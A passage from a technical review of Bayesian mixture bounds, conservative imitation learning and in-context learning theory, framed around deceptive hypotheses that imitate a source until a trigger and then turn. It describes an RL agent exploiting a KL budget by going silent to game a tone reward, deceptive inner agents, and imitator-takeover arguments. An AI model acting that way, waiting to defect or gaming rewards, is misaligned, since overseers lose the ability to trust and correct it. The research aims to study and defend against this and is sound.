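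At each step, the imitator ranks the models by their current weight. It considers only models whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. For example, if one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3.

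In the single-deceiver example, an α below 2^(−20) keeps the true model among those the imitator considers. At the turn, each action has probability zero under one of the two models, so the imitator is certain to ask the demonstrator. The answer eliminates the deceptive hypothesis before it does any damage.

The truth stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so setting α to a hundredth of w gives at least 99 percent. Cohen and colleagues also prove that questions become rarer over time, and that an event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. But the guarantees are weak, because the limit on questions (strictly, on the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking) grows roughly as 1/w⁴ when α is a fixed fraction of w. For two actions, w = 2^(−20) and α = w/100, the limit is about 6 × 10^31. Cohen and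 colleagues call this dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

In practice the imitator may need far fewer questions. In one simulation, a travel agent chose restaurants for three fussy clients, and the imitator had about half a million candidate models of the agent. Over twenty runs, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. However, the candidates included the true model, as the theorems also require, and someone has to estimate w to set α.

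An ordinary mixture gives no such protection when another process optimises against it. Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding good outputs and penalising the model for straying too far from a purely predictive "base" model. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the log ratio between the new model's probabilities and the base model's, averaged over what the new model does. The mixture bound also limits a KL divergence, but the average is over what the trusted human does.

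The direction of the divergence matters. Suppose a trusted human would never press a certain button, and a Bayesian imitator gives pressing it a probability of one in a million. This adds about a millionth of a nat to the imitator's log loss. An agent that always presses the button has a divergence of 13.8 nats from the imitator, which a large budget might allow, but its divergence from the human is infinite.

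*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for an imitator with Solomonoff's weights. For any model of the human, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to maximising the agent's reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the switch adds only a few bits to the program, and the data so far can't lower the second model's weight relative to the first. The second model has the same structure as a deceptive hypothesis, but it needs no motive. An agent can wait for the event and then follow the second model with a small, roughly fixed KL divergence from the imitator, however much human data the imitator has seen.

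They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model from 2023. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. With a KL budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It used most of the budget early on, after which staying silent used little more. With 10 nats it learned the same behaviour less completely. A behaviour that uses the full 10 nats should appear in about one in 22,000 of the base model's conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations are silent even that often. The result supports the claim that an agent can exploit unlikely but simple behaviour in a predictive model. They acknowledge that it doesn't test whether reward-maximising plans are generally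 simple.

The proposed remedy is to use the conservative imitator as the base model. As long as the true model is among those to which the imitator gives substantial weight, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. A KL budget measured against the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured against the human. This approach requires allowing the agent to stop and ask, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

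Kosoy's rule and the conservative imitator face a further obstacle when the mixture exists only inside a transformer. Both require the separate hypotheses' predictions, but the network outputs only an average. A forecast of 50 percent could come from two hypotheses that both assign the outcome 50 percent, or from one that assigns it 100 percent and another that assigns it zero. The imitator would act in the first case and request help in the second.

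### Accurate imitation as an argument for safety

Cohen and Hutter nevertheless argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. A program that took control and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator should imitate well, so anyone who predicts this outcome must explain carefully how the imitation would fail.

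This puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but the argument relies on accurate prediction when an error would matter most. A bounded total loss doesn't guarantee that, as the N-decisions case shows.

Cohen and Hutter therefore also have to argue that such failures are unlikely, and most of their paper rebuts specific accounts of how they could happen. One account concerns a network containing a deceptive agent that imitates humans during training and plans to stop afterwards. They argue that the agent's only useful job during training is to approve the output of the part of the network that does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the agent. They say this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built.

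Their case is also strongest for text like the human text the imitator learned from. Once a language model is several pages into its own document, it is predicting what a human would write next after pages that no human wrote, and its record on human text is weaker evidence of how well it will predict here.

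## The latent-hypothesis account: where the prior weight comes from

### Text from hidden sources

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) express the latent-hypothesis account mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their opening example is a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt has no instruction to name nationalities. They argue that short biographies tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model learns to continue such pages by inferring what kind of page it is reading, and the same inference works on the prompt.

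In their model of pretraining text, each document starts with a "concept" θ, drawn at random with probability p(θ). The concept fixes a hidden Markov model, which generates the document by moving at random among unobserved states and emitting tokens as it goes. Each concept is therefore a hypothesis in the sense used here, and p(θ) is its prior weight. The overall distribution of documents is the mixture ξ.

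Xie and colleagues then assume that the network has learned this distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is one of those in the mixture. Under these assumptions, the network's predictions are those of a Bayesian mixture, so the mixture bound holds for any document generated from one of the concepts.

A prompt made of separate examples differs from a pretraining document, because no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Even the right concept gives the joins between examples a low probability. If each join adds 5 nats to its log loss relative to a predictor that knew how the prompt was built, the excess is about 320 nats after 64 examples and keeps growing with each one. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's most probable answer still converges to the right one, provided each example carries enough evidence against every rival concept to outweigh the effect of the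 joins.

That theorem doesn't limit the total loss. Its main condition also fails for a deceptive hypothesis, because the examples before the hypothesis turns provide no evidence against it, so any protection has to come from the mixture bound itself.

They also trained small networks on artificial text from five concepts, about ten million tokens in all. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. It stayed flat when they trained on a single concept, and in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training.

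### Frequency as prior weight

A predictor that minimises average log loss has to follow Bayes' rule, even though the rule isn't written into the training objective. Suppose 90 percent of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, and 10 percent from a coin that lands heads 40 percent of the time. Then 67 percent of all sequences start with heads, so the best first forecast is 0.67. Of the sequences that start with heads, 94 percent come from the first coin. Heads comes next in 68.2 percent of the sequences that start with heads, so the best second forecast after a head is 0.682. A network that matches these frequencies makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian mixture with prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

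The same holds for any set of sources. If q(x) is the probability that a predictor gives to a whole sequence x, its average total loss on pretraining sequences exceeds the mixture's by

ε = Σ ξ(x)·ln(ξ(x)/q(x)).

This is the KL divergence of q from ξ, which is never negative and is zero only when q and ξ are the same. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) is a review largely of the group's own work. It calls the result "amortized" Bayesian inference because training does the computationally demanding averaging in advance and stores the outcome in the weights. The match is exact only if the network can represent ξ and training finds it, the review adds.

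In small settings, trained networks can match an exact Bayesian mixture very closely. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coin flips whose bias changed at unannounced moments. Over 256 flips, the networks' total loss came within roughly a hundredth of a nat of the exact mixture's, and their forecasts adjusted quickly after each change. Networks trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, as would an exact mixture with the first pattern's weights.

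On this account, a source's prior weight is its share of the pretraining distribution. Simplicity matters only to the extent that simple sources are common. A source that produces one document in a thousand has a limit of 6.9 nats, regardless of the length of its shortest program.

In a mixture learned from text, a deceptive hypothesis gets its weight from documents that follow an honest source for a while and then deliberately say something false, such as hoaxes or the letters of confidence tricksters. Its weight therefore doesn't depend on whether a deceptive program is shorter than an honest one, which Cohen and Christiano dispute. Christiano's point about padding short programs with extra bits doesn't apply either, because padding doesn't add documents to the corpus. If one technical manual in 10,000 were deceptive in this way, the exact mixture would give the deceptive hypothesis about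 1/10,000 of the weight until the false statement, so the hypothesis would barely change the mixture's forecast there. The deceptive share depends on the kind of text, and it could be most of the total among emails that promise large returns on a small deposit.

The weights of similar sources also add together. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025) prove in *The Universality Lens* that a mixture's expected excess loss depends on the combined weight of all the hypotheses close to the truth. One person's emails might make up a billionth of a corpus, which gives a limit of 20.7 nats. People who write in nearly the same way might make up one part in 100,000. If predicting this person as one of them adds at most 3 nats of loss over the whole context, the limit falls to 11.5 + 3 = 14.5 nats. As with the single neighbour discussed earlier, the person's own emails needn't be in the corpus.

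### From average loss to the loss on one source

A real network only approximates ξ, and training measures its shortfall ε as an average over all sources. To find out what this implies for a single source μ with weight w, split the network's expected excess loss on μ into two parts. One is the mixture's own excess, which is at most ln(1/w). The other is the average of ln(ξ(x)/q(x)) over sequences from μ, which is how far the network falls short of the mixture on that source. A limit on this part takes three steps:

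1. Ignore the sequences on which the network does better than the mixture. This can only raise the figure.
2. Dominance, ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x), means that no sequence is more than 1/w times as common under μ as in pretraining. The average shortfall on μ is therefore at most 1/w times the average shortfall over pretraining.
3. The average shortfall over pretraining can exceed ε, because ε also counts the network's gains on other sequences. Since ln t ≤ t − 1, the average gain is at most the sum of q(x) − ξ(x) over the sequences where q is larger. This sum is the total variation distance between q and ξ, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits it to √(ε/2).

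Together these steps give

expected excess loss on μ ≤ ln(1/w) + (ε + √(ε/2))/w.

A more careful treatment of the gains removes the square root. Adding q(x) − ξ(x) to each sequence's term in ε makes every term at least zero. The total is still at most ε, because q and ξ each sum to one over all sequences. Dominance multiplies this total by at most 1/w, and removing the added amounts then raises the limit by at most 1 nat. The limit becomes ln(1/w) + ε/w + 1, which grows in the same way as Li and Teng's published limit. For ε = 0.01, the two versions compare as follows.

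| Source's share of pretraining | Exact mixture's limit (nats) | Added by the Pinsker version | Added by the sharper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 1/1000 | 6.9 | 81 | 11 |
| 2^(−20) | 13.9 | about 85,000 | about 10,500 |

So a network this close to the mixture inherits a useful bound for common sources. For a source that writes one document in a million, the bound is nearly worthless. A better proof could not make it useful, because Li and Teng's predictor, which they built to perform badly, can lose about 10,400 nats more than the exact mixture on such a source. For a source that is absent from pretraining and has no near neighbours there, w is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

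An ε of 0.01 is also optimistic for a language model, because ε is a total over the whole context. If a network's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the ideal, its ε over 10,000 tokens is 100. For a source with a weight of one in a thousand, the sharper limit is then about 100,000 nats, or 10 per token, which is close to the loss of 10.8 per token from guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Nobody knows the true ε for a large language model, since nobody can compute the exact mixture for ordinary text.

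These figures are limits, and a network may do far better on rare sources because what it learns from common ones carries over. But that protection would come from how the network generalises, which the mixture bound doesn't cover.

Some published statements skip this step. Genewein and colleagues split a network's loss on a source μ into the source's own randomness, the mixture's excess and an "approximation gap", which they write as the KL divergence between mixture and network. That divergence is ε, an average over the mixture's sequences. The formula needs an average over μ's sequences, which can be about 1/w times as large. In a footnote to *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) remark that an approximation's errors at each step would, if suitably formalised, simply add to Solomonoff's bound. This is correct for errors measured on μ's own sequences,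 but training controls these errors only on average across sources.

Experiments by Xie and colleagues show that average loss can track performance on unusual sequences only loosely. In one setting, a 12-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on held-out documents and answered 81 percent of prompts correctly. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time into a running memory, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96 percent correctly. Prompts are rare under the pretraining distribution, so the two networks could differ widely on them with almost no effect on their average loss.

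Other recent theory mostly describes what happens in the limit. In *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, Zhang and Xing (2026) study another type of network with a running memory, using noisy measurements of a hidden quantity that changes over time according to a linear rule. They prove that the network's forecasts converge to the Bayesian ones as the number of training tasks and the context length grow. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible parameters and that the prior covers every task, and it applies to "almost every" task. It does not bound the loss that a particular rare task could cause before the forecasts converge. Genewein and colleagues list practical bounds for networks of finite size, with finite data and imperfect training, as an open problem.

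### Tasks outside the pretraining set

Networks sometimes predict well on sources they never saw in pretraining. The best-known demonstration is *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). In its experiments, a task is a hidden list of eight numbers. Each input is also eight numbers, and its target is the sum of those numbers weighted by the hidden ones, plus noise. The transformer reads up to 16 input-target pairs from one task and predicts each target in turn.

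The network was trained only on a fixed set of M randomly drawn tasks, then compared with two ideal predictors. The first is the exact Bayesian mixture over the M training tasks, each with weight 1/M, which achieves the lowest possible training loss. The second is ridge regression, which is also Bayesian but uses a continuous prior over all possible tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the mixture over those tasks and did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (about 16,000 to 33,000), training on more sequences per task brought the network closer to the mixture. Above that threshold, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, and the network did about as well as possible on new tasks but had a higher training loss than the mixture would have had.

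Raventós and colleagues tested two simple explanations. The first was that the network had not trained for long enough, but training a smaller model for four times as many steps did not move the threshold. The second was that the network had stored the training tasks imprecisely, so that each one blurred into its neighbours. But even when they gave the mixture the best possible amount of blur, the network still beat it on new tasks.

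Above the threshold, the network covers tasks that have no weight in the pretraining mixture, but it loses the fixed mixture bound on the tasks it did see. For the exact mixture over 2^15 tasks, that bound is 10.4 nats for each task, however long the context. Ridge regression spreads its weight over a continuous class with eight parameters, so its bound grows roughly as 4·ln n (if we read both predictors as giving probabilities with the right amount of noise). Neither class contains a task that changes partway through the context, so these experiments don't test recovery after a turn.

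Later work suggests that which predictor a network learns also depends on how long it trains. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same two kinds of predictor in three settings: drawing balls from urns, regression and classification. With an intermediate number of training tasks, networks first behaved like the general predictor and later like the mixture over the training tasks. The paper explains this shift as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The mixture fits the data better but is more complex because it has to store every task, and the better fit counts for more as training goes on. A formula based on this trade-off, with three fitted parameters, closely predicted the networks' outputs without access to their weights.

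Wurgaft and colleagues also found that the time before the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. A network above the 2023 threshold might therefore still switch if trained for long enough. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) considers this possibility and another, that the network is too small to represent the mixture accurately. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which gives some support to the second explanation. But the paper's main network has 2.65 million parameters, and the second explanation requires that this be too few to represent a mixture of about 256 tasks well enough. Too little training also fits imperfectly, because near the threshold the switch happens well before training ends.

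Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, each with ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving between them. They report evidence for two thresholds in K. Below the lower threshold, the network learns to identify which chain it is reading and uses that chain's stored table. Just above it, the network first learns to estimate the table from the context, which works for any chain, and only later switches to stored tables. The delay before the switch grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance between K and the higher threshold. They therefore hypothesise that above the higher threshold the network never switches, because it can't reliably store and retrieve that many chains.

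Between the thresholds, further training lowers the average loss but ruins the predictions for unseen chains, so a lower average loss there does not mean broader coverage. The network covered those chains because of a temporary bias toward a simpler method, which the training objective gradually removed.

These results also limit the claim that prior weight is frequency to the predictor with the lowest possible loss. The prior implied by an actual network's forecasts also depends on the network's size, how long it was trained and a bias towards simpler predictors. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks or measure their diversity, so nobody can say which side of these thresholds a language model is on.

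### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to make simpler sources more frequent in the training data by generating it with random programs in a language with seven instructions. If each bit of a program is a fair coin flip, a particular program of L bits occurs with probability 2^(−L), so simple sources appear more often, in exactly the proportions that Solomonoff's predictor uses. As the limits on program length, running time and output length rise, the distribution of the data converges to Solomonoff's. A network that matched the data perfectly would converge to it too, though they call the assumptions behind this step unrealistic.

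Their training runs used at most 64 million sequences, or about 2^26. A source that random programs produce with probability 2^(−40) had less than one chance in 10,000 of appearing even once. Solomonoff's predictor would have a limit of 28 nats for that source. The network almost certainly never saw it, so any skill it has there would come from generalising.

Transformers trained on program outputs did learn something transferable, becoming slightly more accurate on a separate set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string. Another experiment used sources for which an exact Bayesian predictor is known. A large transformer matched that predictor on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. The transformers failed on sequences four times as long, whereas the exact predictor works at any length. So a long context can take a network outside its pretraining distribution even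 when the source is familiar, which matters here because a turn may come late. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

They also prove that the random programs needn't come from fair coin flips. Almost any computable distribution over programs gives a universal mixture, as long as it leaves no program out and the probability of any one endless program tends to zero. This makes the method more practical, since a better choice of distribution produced 137 times as many interesting programs. But universality alone doesn't guarantee a tight limit. A distribution could cut an honest source's weight from 2^(−20) to 2^(−1000) and still be universal, while the limit for that source would rise from 14 to 693 nats.

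### Ordinary text as universal data

Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to language models. They suggest that a large, varied collection of code, mathematics and literature is a heavily biased but approximately universal distribution, and that training on it therefore moves a network towards Solomonoff's predictor. They also cite Wan and Mei (2025) for a formal argument that next-token prediction in language models implements approximate Solomonoff induction.

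The review's main evidence is about compression. Any predictor can serve as a compressor, and better predictions give smaller files. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on text, shrank image data to 48.0 percent of its original size, compared with 61.7 percent for the image format PNG. It shrank speech recordings to 21.0 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the model itself, which is far larger than the files. The model's in-context learning evidently extends well beyond text. But much smaller networks, with up to 20 million parameters, compressed only the kinds of data they had trained on well and did poorly on other kinds.

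However, compression scores are averages over ordinary images and recordings, so a predictor can score very well on average and still fail badly after a rare opening. Nor are the scores evidence that a network gives programs Solomonoff-like weights, because it could do well on images by generalising from patterns in text, whatever weight it in effect gives to other short programs. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that even very large text collections don't cover the outputs of all programs, and that a network may deviate arbitrarily from the Bayesian predictor outside the pretraining distribution. They also mention tests that found systematic departures from Bayesian behaviour in large language models.

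An argument that language models approximate Solomonoff induction would justify the mixture bound only if it also gave, for each source, a positive fraction w such that the network assigns every sequence at least w times the probability that the source assigns it. The argument from Putnam shows that no such fraction exists for some computable sources. The useful question is therefore which sources a text-trained network does dominate in this sense, and with what w. Answering this would require measuring the network's losses on rare sources one at a time, including sources that behave normally for thousands of tokens and then change.

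## The algorithm-selection account: picking is not averaging

On the algorithm-selection account, whether a frozen transformer inherits the mixture bound depends on how it combines its learning procedures. It is a Bayesian mixture again if it averages the procedures' forecasts and keeps reweighting them by past performance. If it instead follows whichever procedure has predicted best so far, its total error can be exponentially larger, especially when deceptive hypotheses start predicting badly one after another.

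### Validating and testing

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a single transformer can choose between learning procedures without being told which to use. Each prompt contains example inputs paired with their answers, followed by a new input whose answer the transformer has to predict. The examples within a prompt are drawn independently from one distribution, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

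In one construction, the network chooses among procedures by validation. It splits the examples into two parts, fits several procedures to the first, measures each one's average loss on the second, and predicts with the one with the lowest loss. Three transformer layers are enough to score and choose, once other layers have computed the procedures' forecasts. More precisely, the network blends all the procedures whose average loss is within a small margin γ of the lowest, so a procedure that leads by more than γ gets all the weight.

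The guarantee is that the output's expected loss on a fresh example exceeds the best procedure's by at most γ plus a term proportional to the largest gap between any procedure's validation score and its true expected loss. That gap is usually small when there are many independent validation examples.

Bai and colleagues apply this to ridge regression, which fits a linear rule while shrinking its coefficients towards zero. Noisier data require more shrinkage. If each prompt has one of K noise levels, the exact Bayesian predictor averages K ridge regressions, with weights that depend on the data in a complicated way. Their transformer validates the K regressions against each other instead of computing those weights. For large enough problems, its expected squared error after N examples is within a constant multiple of (ln K/N)^(1/3) of the Bayesian minimum.

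That rate is slow, since halving the limit takes eight times as many examples. The limits also don't add up to a finite total. Summed over prompts of every length up to N, they grow in proportion to N^(2/3), so even on independent examples this theorem gives nothing like the mixture bound. (The true total may be much smaller, because these are only upper limits.)

The other construction tests the data before choosing a procedure. For example, one attention layer can check whether every answer so far is either 0 or 1. If so, the network runs logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no answers. If the answers clearly aren't all 0 or 1, it fits a straight-line rule.

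These are proofs that suitable weights exist for a transformer with a slightly simplified attention step. Bai and colleagues also show that a network trained on enough prompts will have an average loss close to that of the best transformer of its size. But a network can reach a low average loss by another method, so the theorem doesn't show that training produces either construction.

### Why validation misses a turn

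Suppose a prompt has 100 examples, and the network fits its procedures on 50 and validates them on the other 50. A deceptive procedure copies the best honest one through the hundredth example and answers falsely from the 101st. The two give identical answers on the validation examples, so they get identical scores, and the blend may give the deceptive procedure a large share of the weight. If the deceptive procedure instead scored slightly better than the honest ones, by more than γ, it would get all the weight.

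This can happen even when the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The guarantee assumes that each fitted procedure is a fixed function of the input, so its errors on validation examples are a fair sample of its later errors. If a procedure's answers also depend on the input's position in the prompt, that assumption fails, and its record over the first hundred positions has no bearing on the next one.

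A deceptive procedure could instead answer falsely only on a rare kind of input. If that kind makes up one input in a thousand, there is a 95 percent chance that none of the 50 validation examples belongs to it. The guarantee covers this case, but it limits only the expected loss, and a rare input contributes little to that loss however harmful the false answer would be.

The test-first construction has the same weakness. A deceptive procedure can fit the data so far just as well as an honest one, and no summary of those data can distinguish them.

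A network could repeat the validation as new answers arrive, and the deceptive procedure's false answers would then count against it. But if other deceptive procedures have yet to give false answers, the network may select one of them next. The total damage depends on how many wrong procedures the network can select before it reaches an honest one.

### The price of following one favourite

Poland and Hutter analyse a predictor that updates its weights by Bayes' rule, as a mixture does, but predicts using only the hypothesis with the largest weight. They call this minimum description length prediction, also known as maximum a posteriori prediction. Its total expected squared error is at most 21/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. A less common variant finds the best hypothesis separately for each possible next symbol and rescales the resulting scores to sum to one. For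 this variant, the same error is at most 2/w.

| Prior weight of the truth | Mixture: ln(1/w) | Best for each symbol: 2/w | Single favourite: 21/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.3 | 20 | 210 |
| 1/1000 | 6.9 | 2,000 | 21,000 |
| 2^(−20) | 13.9 | 2.1 million | 22 million |

These limits are for squared error. For log loss, a predictor that uses only the most probable hypothesis may have no finite limit. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only two hypotheses, with equal weights, are "fair" and "always tails". If the first flip is tails, "always tails" becomes more probable, and the predictor gives heads a probability of zero on the second flip. Half the time that flip is heads, and the loss is infinite. A mixture would have given heads a probability of 1/6 and lost 1.8 nats.

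Poland and Hutter show that the limits of order 1/w cannot be improved in general, except in the constant. In their simplest example, the true sequence consists entirely of ones. Each of N − 1 rivals predicts ones up to a different step and zeros from then on, and all N hypotheses have equal weight. At each of the first N − 1 steps, exactly one surviving rival predicts a zero. The 2/w variant compares only the best hypothesis predicting a zero with the best predicting a one, so this rival counts as much as all the others together, and the forecast is fifty-fifty. The total squared error is (N − 1)/2. With a thousand hypotheses, that is about 500, compared with a limit of 6.9 for the mixture.

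The same thing can also happen when every hypothesis is an ordinary coin. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, take a fair coin as the truth and add alternatives with biases of 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, each half as far from 0.5 as the last. If all the hypotheses have equal weight w, the total expected squared error from predicting with the most probable hypothesis is at least (1/w − 5)/84. For w = 2^(−20), this lower bound is about 12,500, while the mixture's upper bound is 13.9.

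The coin result is much less alarming in practice than it sounds, because the expected error at any single step is always small and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n flips. The total grows so large only because this slow decline continues for about 2^(1/w) flips, a number with hundreds of thousands of digits when w = 2^(−20). Over the first million flips, the sum of 1/n is only about 14. Poland and Hutter call this behaviour tolerable, whereas the rivals that switch from ones to zeros keep the error high for about 1/w steps in a row.

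The size of the coin result also depends on how the false biases are arranged. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, give conditions on the prior under which a predictor that uses only the coin it rates most probable does about as well as a mixture. They don't claim this for hypotheses whose predictions change partway through, and the ones-and-zeros example shows that such a claim would require a further assumption.

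The contrast also holds for prompts made of example pairs. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*, allow the inputs to come from any process, as long as the answers come from a hypothesis in the class. When errors are measured by squared Hellinger distance, the bounds are again ln(1/w) for the mixture and 21/w for the favourite.

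### A thousand deceptive hypotheses

Suppose a thousand deceptive hypotheses replace the single one in the earlier example. The truth still has a prior weight of 2^(−20), and the deceptive hypotheses share the rest almost equally, so each has about 0.001. They make their first false predictions one at a time, heaviest first, and each one's weight drops to zero when it does.

When the first hypothesis turns, 99.9 percent of the mixture's weight is on hypotheses that predict the true symbol, so the mixture loses only 0.001 nats. The selector, which follows the heaviest hypothesis, makes a completely wrong forecast because that hypothesis is the one that turned. It then switches to the next heaviest hypothesis, which is the next to turn.

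| Turns so far | Deceptive hypotheses left | Mixture's total loss (nats) | Selector's wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.69 | 500 |
| 900 | 100 | 2.30 | 900 |
| 990 | 10 | 4.61 | 990 |
| 999 | 1 | 6.91 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 13.86 | 1,000 |

The mixture favours the wrong symbol only at the last turn, when the one remaining deceptive hypothesis has about a thousand times the truth's weight. That forecast accounts for half of the mixture's total loss. The selector is wrong a thousand times. If each deceptive hypothesis gave the true symbol a probability of 1 percent at its turn, instead of zero, the selector would lose 4.6 nats each time, or about 4,600 nats in total. The mixture would still lose at most 13.9 nats.

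The selector does so badly because its whole forecast can come from a hypothesis with a thousandth of the weight. Each time a hypothesis turns, the mixture's loss depends on that hypothesis's share of the remaining weight.

The order of the turns greatly affects the selector's errors but not the mixture's total. If the deceptive hypotheses turn from lightest to heaviest, the selector makes only one error, because the hypothesis it picks is right until the last turn. In a random order, the hypothesis with the j-th largest weight is the selector's pick when it turns only if all the heavier ones have already turned, which has probability 1/j. The expected number of errors is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5. So a selector could do about as well as a mixture without deliberate protection, provided nothing puts the turns in a bad order.

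Michael Cohen replied similarly in the comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He accepted that the error bound for following the highest-weighted hypothesis is inversely proportional to the true hypothesis's weight, w, and that Paul Christiano's N-decision case is the kind that shows this. But he called it "pretty preposterous" that in the real world each successive favourite would be wrong at the next step. He expected ordinary evidence to keep ruling out many rivals at once, in which case the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

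Christiano agreed that this would hold for a while. He wanted someone to formalise it, because the safety argument would then depend mainly on this step and not on the theorem. Cohen thought that might be hard without just adding his informal claim as an assumption.

Ordinary evidence doesn't rule out deceptive hypotheses, though, and the bad order could arise naturally among them. If weights are based on program length, specifying step t takes about log₂ t bits, so a hypothesis that turns at step 1,000 gets roughly a tenth of the weight of an otherwise identical one that turns at step 100. Among hypotheses with such timers, the heaviest one remaining is usually the next to turn (exceptions include round numbers, which have short descriptions). This is a problem for a selector only if the deceptive hypotheses outweigh the true one to begin with.

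In a frozen transformer, the weights come from the pretraining text. Testing Cohen's claim for in-context learning would therefore require finding where real documents depart from their earlier pattern.

### Weighting procedures by their past loss

A network can avoid the problem by averaging over its procedures. If it gives each procedure a starting weight v and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, each procedure's weight is proportional to v·e^(−L), where L is its total log loss so far.

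This soft selection is a Bayesian mixture with procedures in place of simpler hypotheses. A learning procedure that forecasts each next symbol already counts as a hypothesis, however much computation it does along the way. Dominance therefore holds as before, and on every sequence

total loss of the network ≤ total loss of any one procedure + ln(1/v).

With ten equally weighted procedures, the network's log loss exceeds that of the best procedure by at most 2.3 nats. With a thousand, the limit is 6.9 nats. These bounds hold even if the examples are not independent. If the best procedure has weight v in the network and is itself a mixture that gives the true hypothesis weight w, the network's loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most ln(1/v) + ln(1/w).

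This would solve the problem described in the last section, where the networks in Raventós and colleagues' experiments gained coverage of new tasks but no longer had the fixed limit on memorised ones. A network that gave a starting weight of one half to the mixture over memorised tasks and one half to ridge regression would lose at most 0.7 nats more than the better of the two. With 2^15 memorised tasks, its limit on those would rise only from 10.4 to 11.1 nats, and it would keep ridge regression's coverage of new ones.

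The weights must depend on total log loss. If they depended on the average loss per example, they would hardly change when a deceptive hypothesis started predicting badly late in a long context, since one bad forecast barely changes an average over a thousand examples. If they amplified differences in total loss, the network would behave more like a selector, and a hypothesis with slightly lower loss would again determine the whole forecast.

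Soft selection also has to keep computing forecasts from every procedure. Christiano expected efficient algorithms to run just one hypothesis most of the time, while Vanessa Kosoy thought they could probably consider several plausible ones. Picking one procedure wouldn't reduce computation in Bai and colleagues' validation construction, since the network runs all K procedures before choosing between them. Only the test-first construction could avoid running procedures it isn't going to use.

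Pretraining should favour averaging where two common sources are hard to tell apart. In the earlier example of two equally likely coins, with biases of 0.7 and 0.4, the averaged forecast of 0.55 has an expected loss of 0.688 nats on the first flip, while picking the 0.7 coin has an expected loss of 0.738. A gap of 0.05 nats is large enough to affect what the network learns if the sequences are frequent, but it barely affects training if they are rare. A network could therefore average well over common sources that are hard to tell apart and still pick a single source after a rare opening.

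### What trained networks do

Bai and colleagues trained one transformer on linear problems with two noise levels, 0.1 and 0.5. It came close to the best possible error on both, and after 20 examples it beat ridge regression with any fixed amount of shrinkage. Networks trained on one noise level did well on that level and worse on the other. So the network trained on both levels adapted its method to the context. The experiment can't show whether it was picking or averaging, because their theorem implies that, with enough independent examples, a network that picks makes nearly the same predictions as the exact Bayesian average.

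Wurgaft and colleagues provide more direct evidence about how trained networks combine strategies. In one of their three settings, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of D urns. Each urn has its own mix of ball types, of which there are typically eight. A memorising predictor averages over the D training urns by Bayes' rule. A generalising predictor gives each type a probability proportional to one plus the number of times it has appeared so far, which is the correct Bayesian forecast for an urn drawn at random from all possible urns.

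They modelled the network's forecast as

a × (memorising forecast) + (1 − a) × (generalising forecast).

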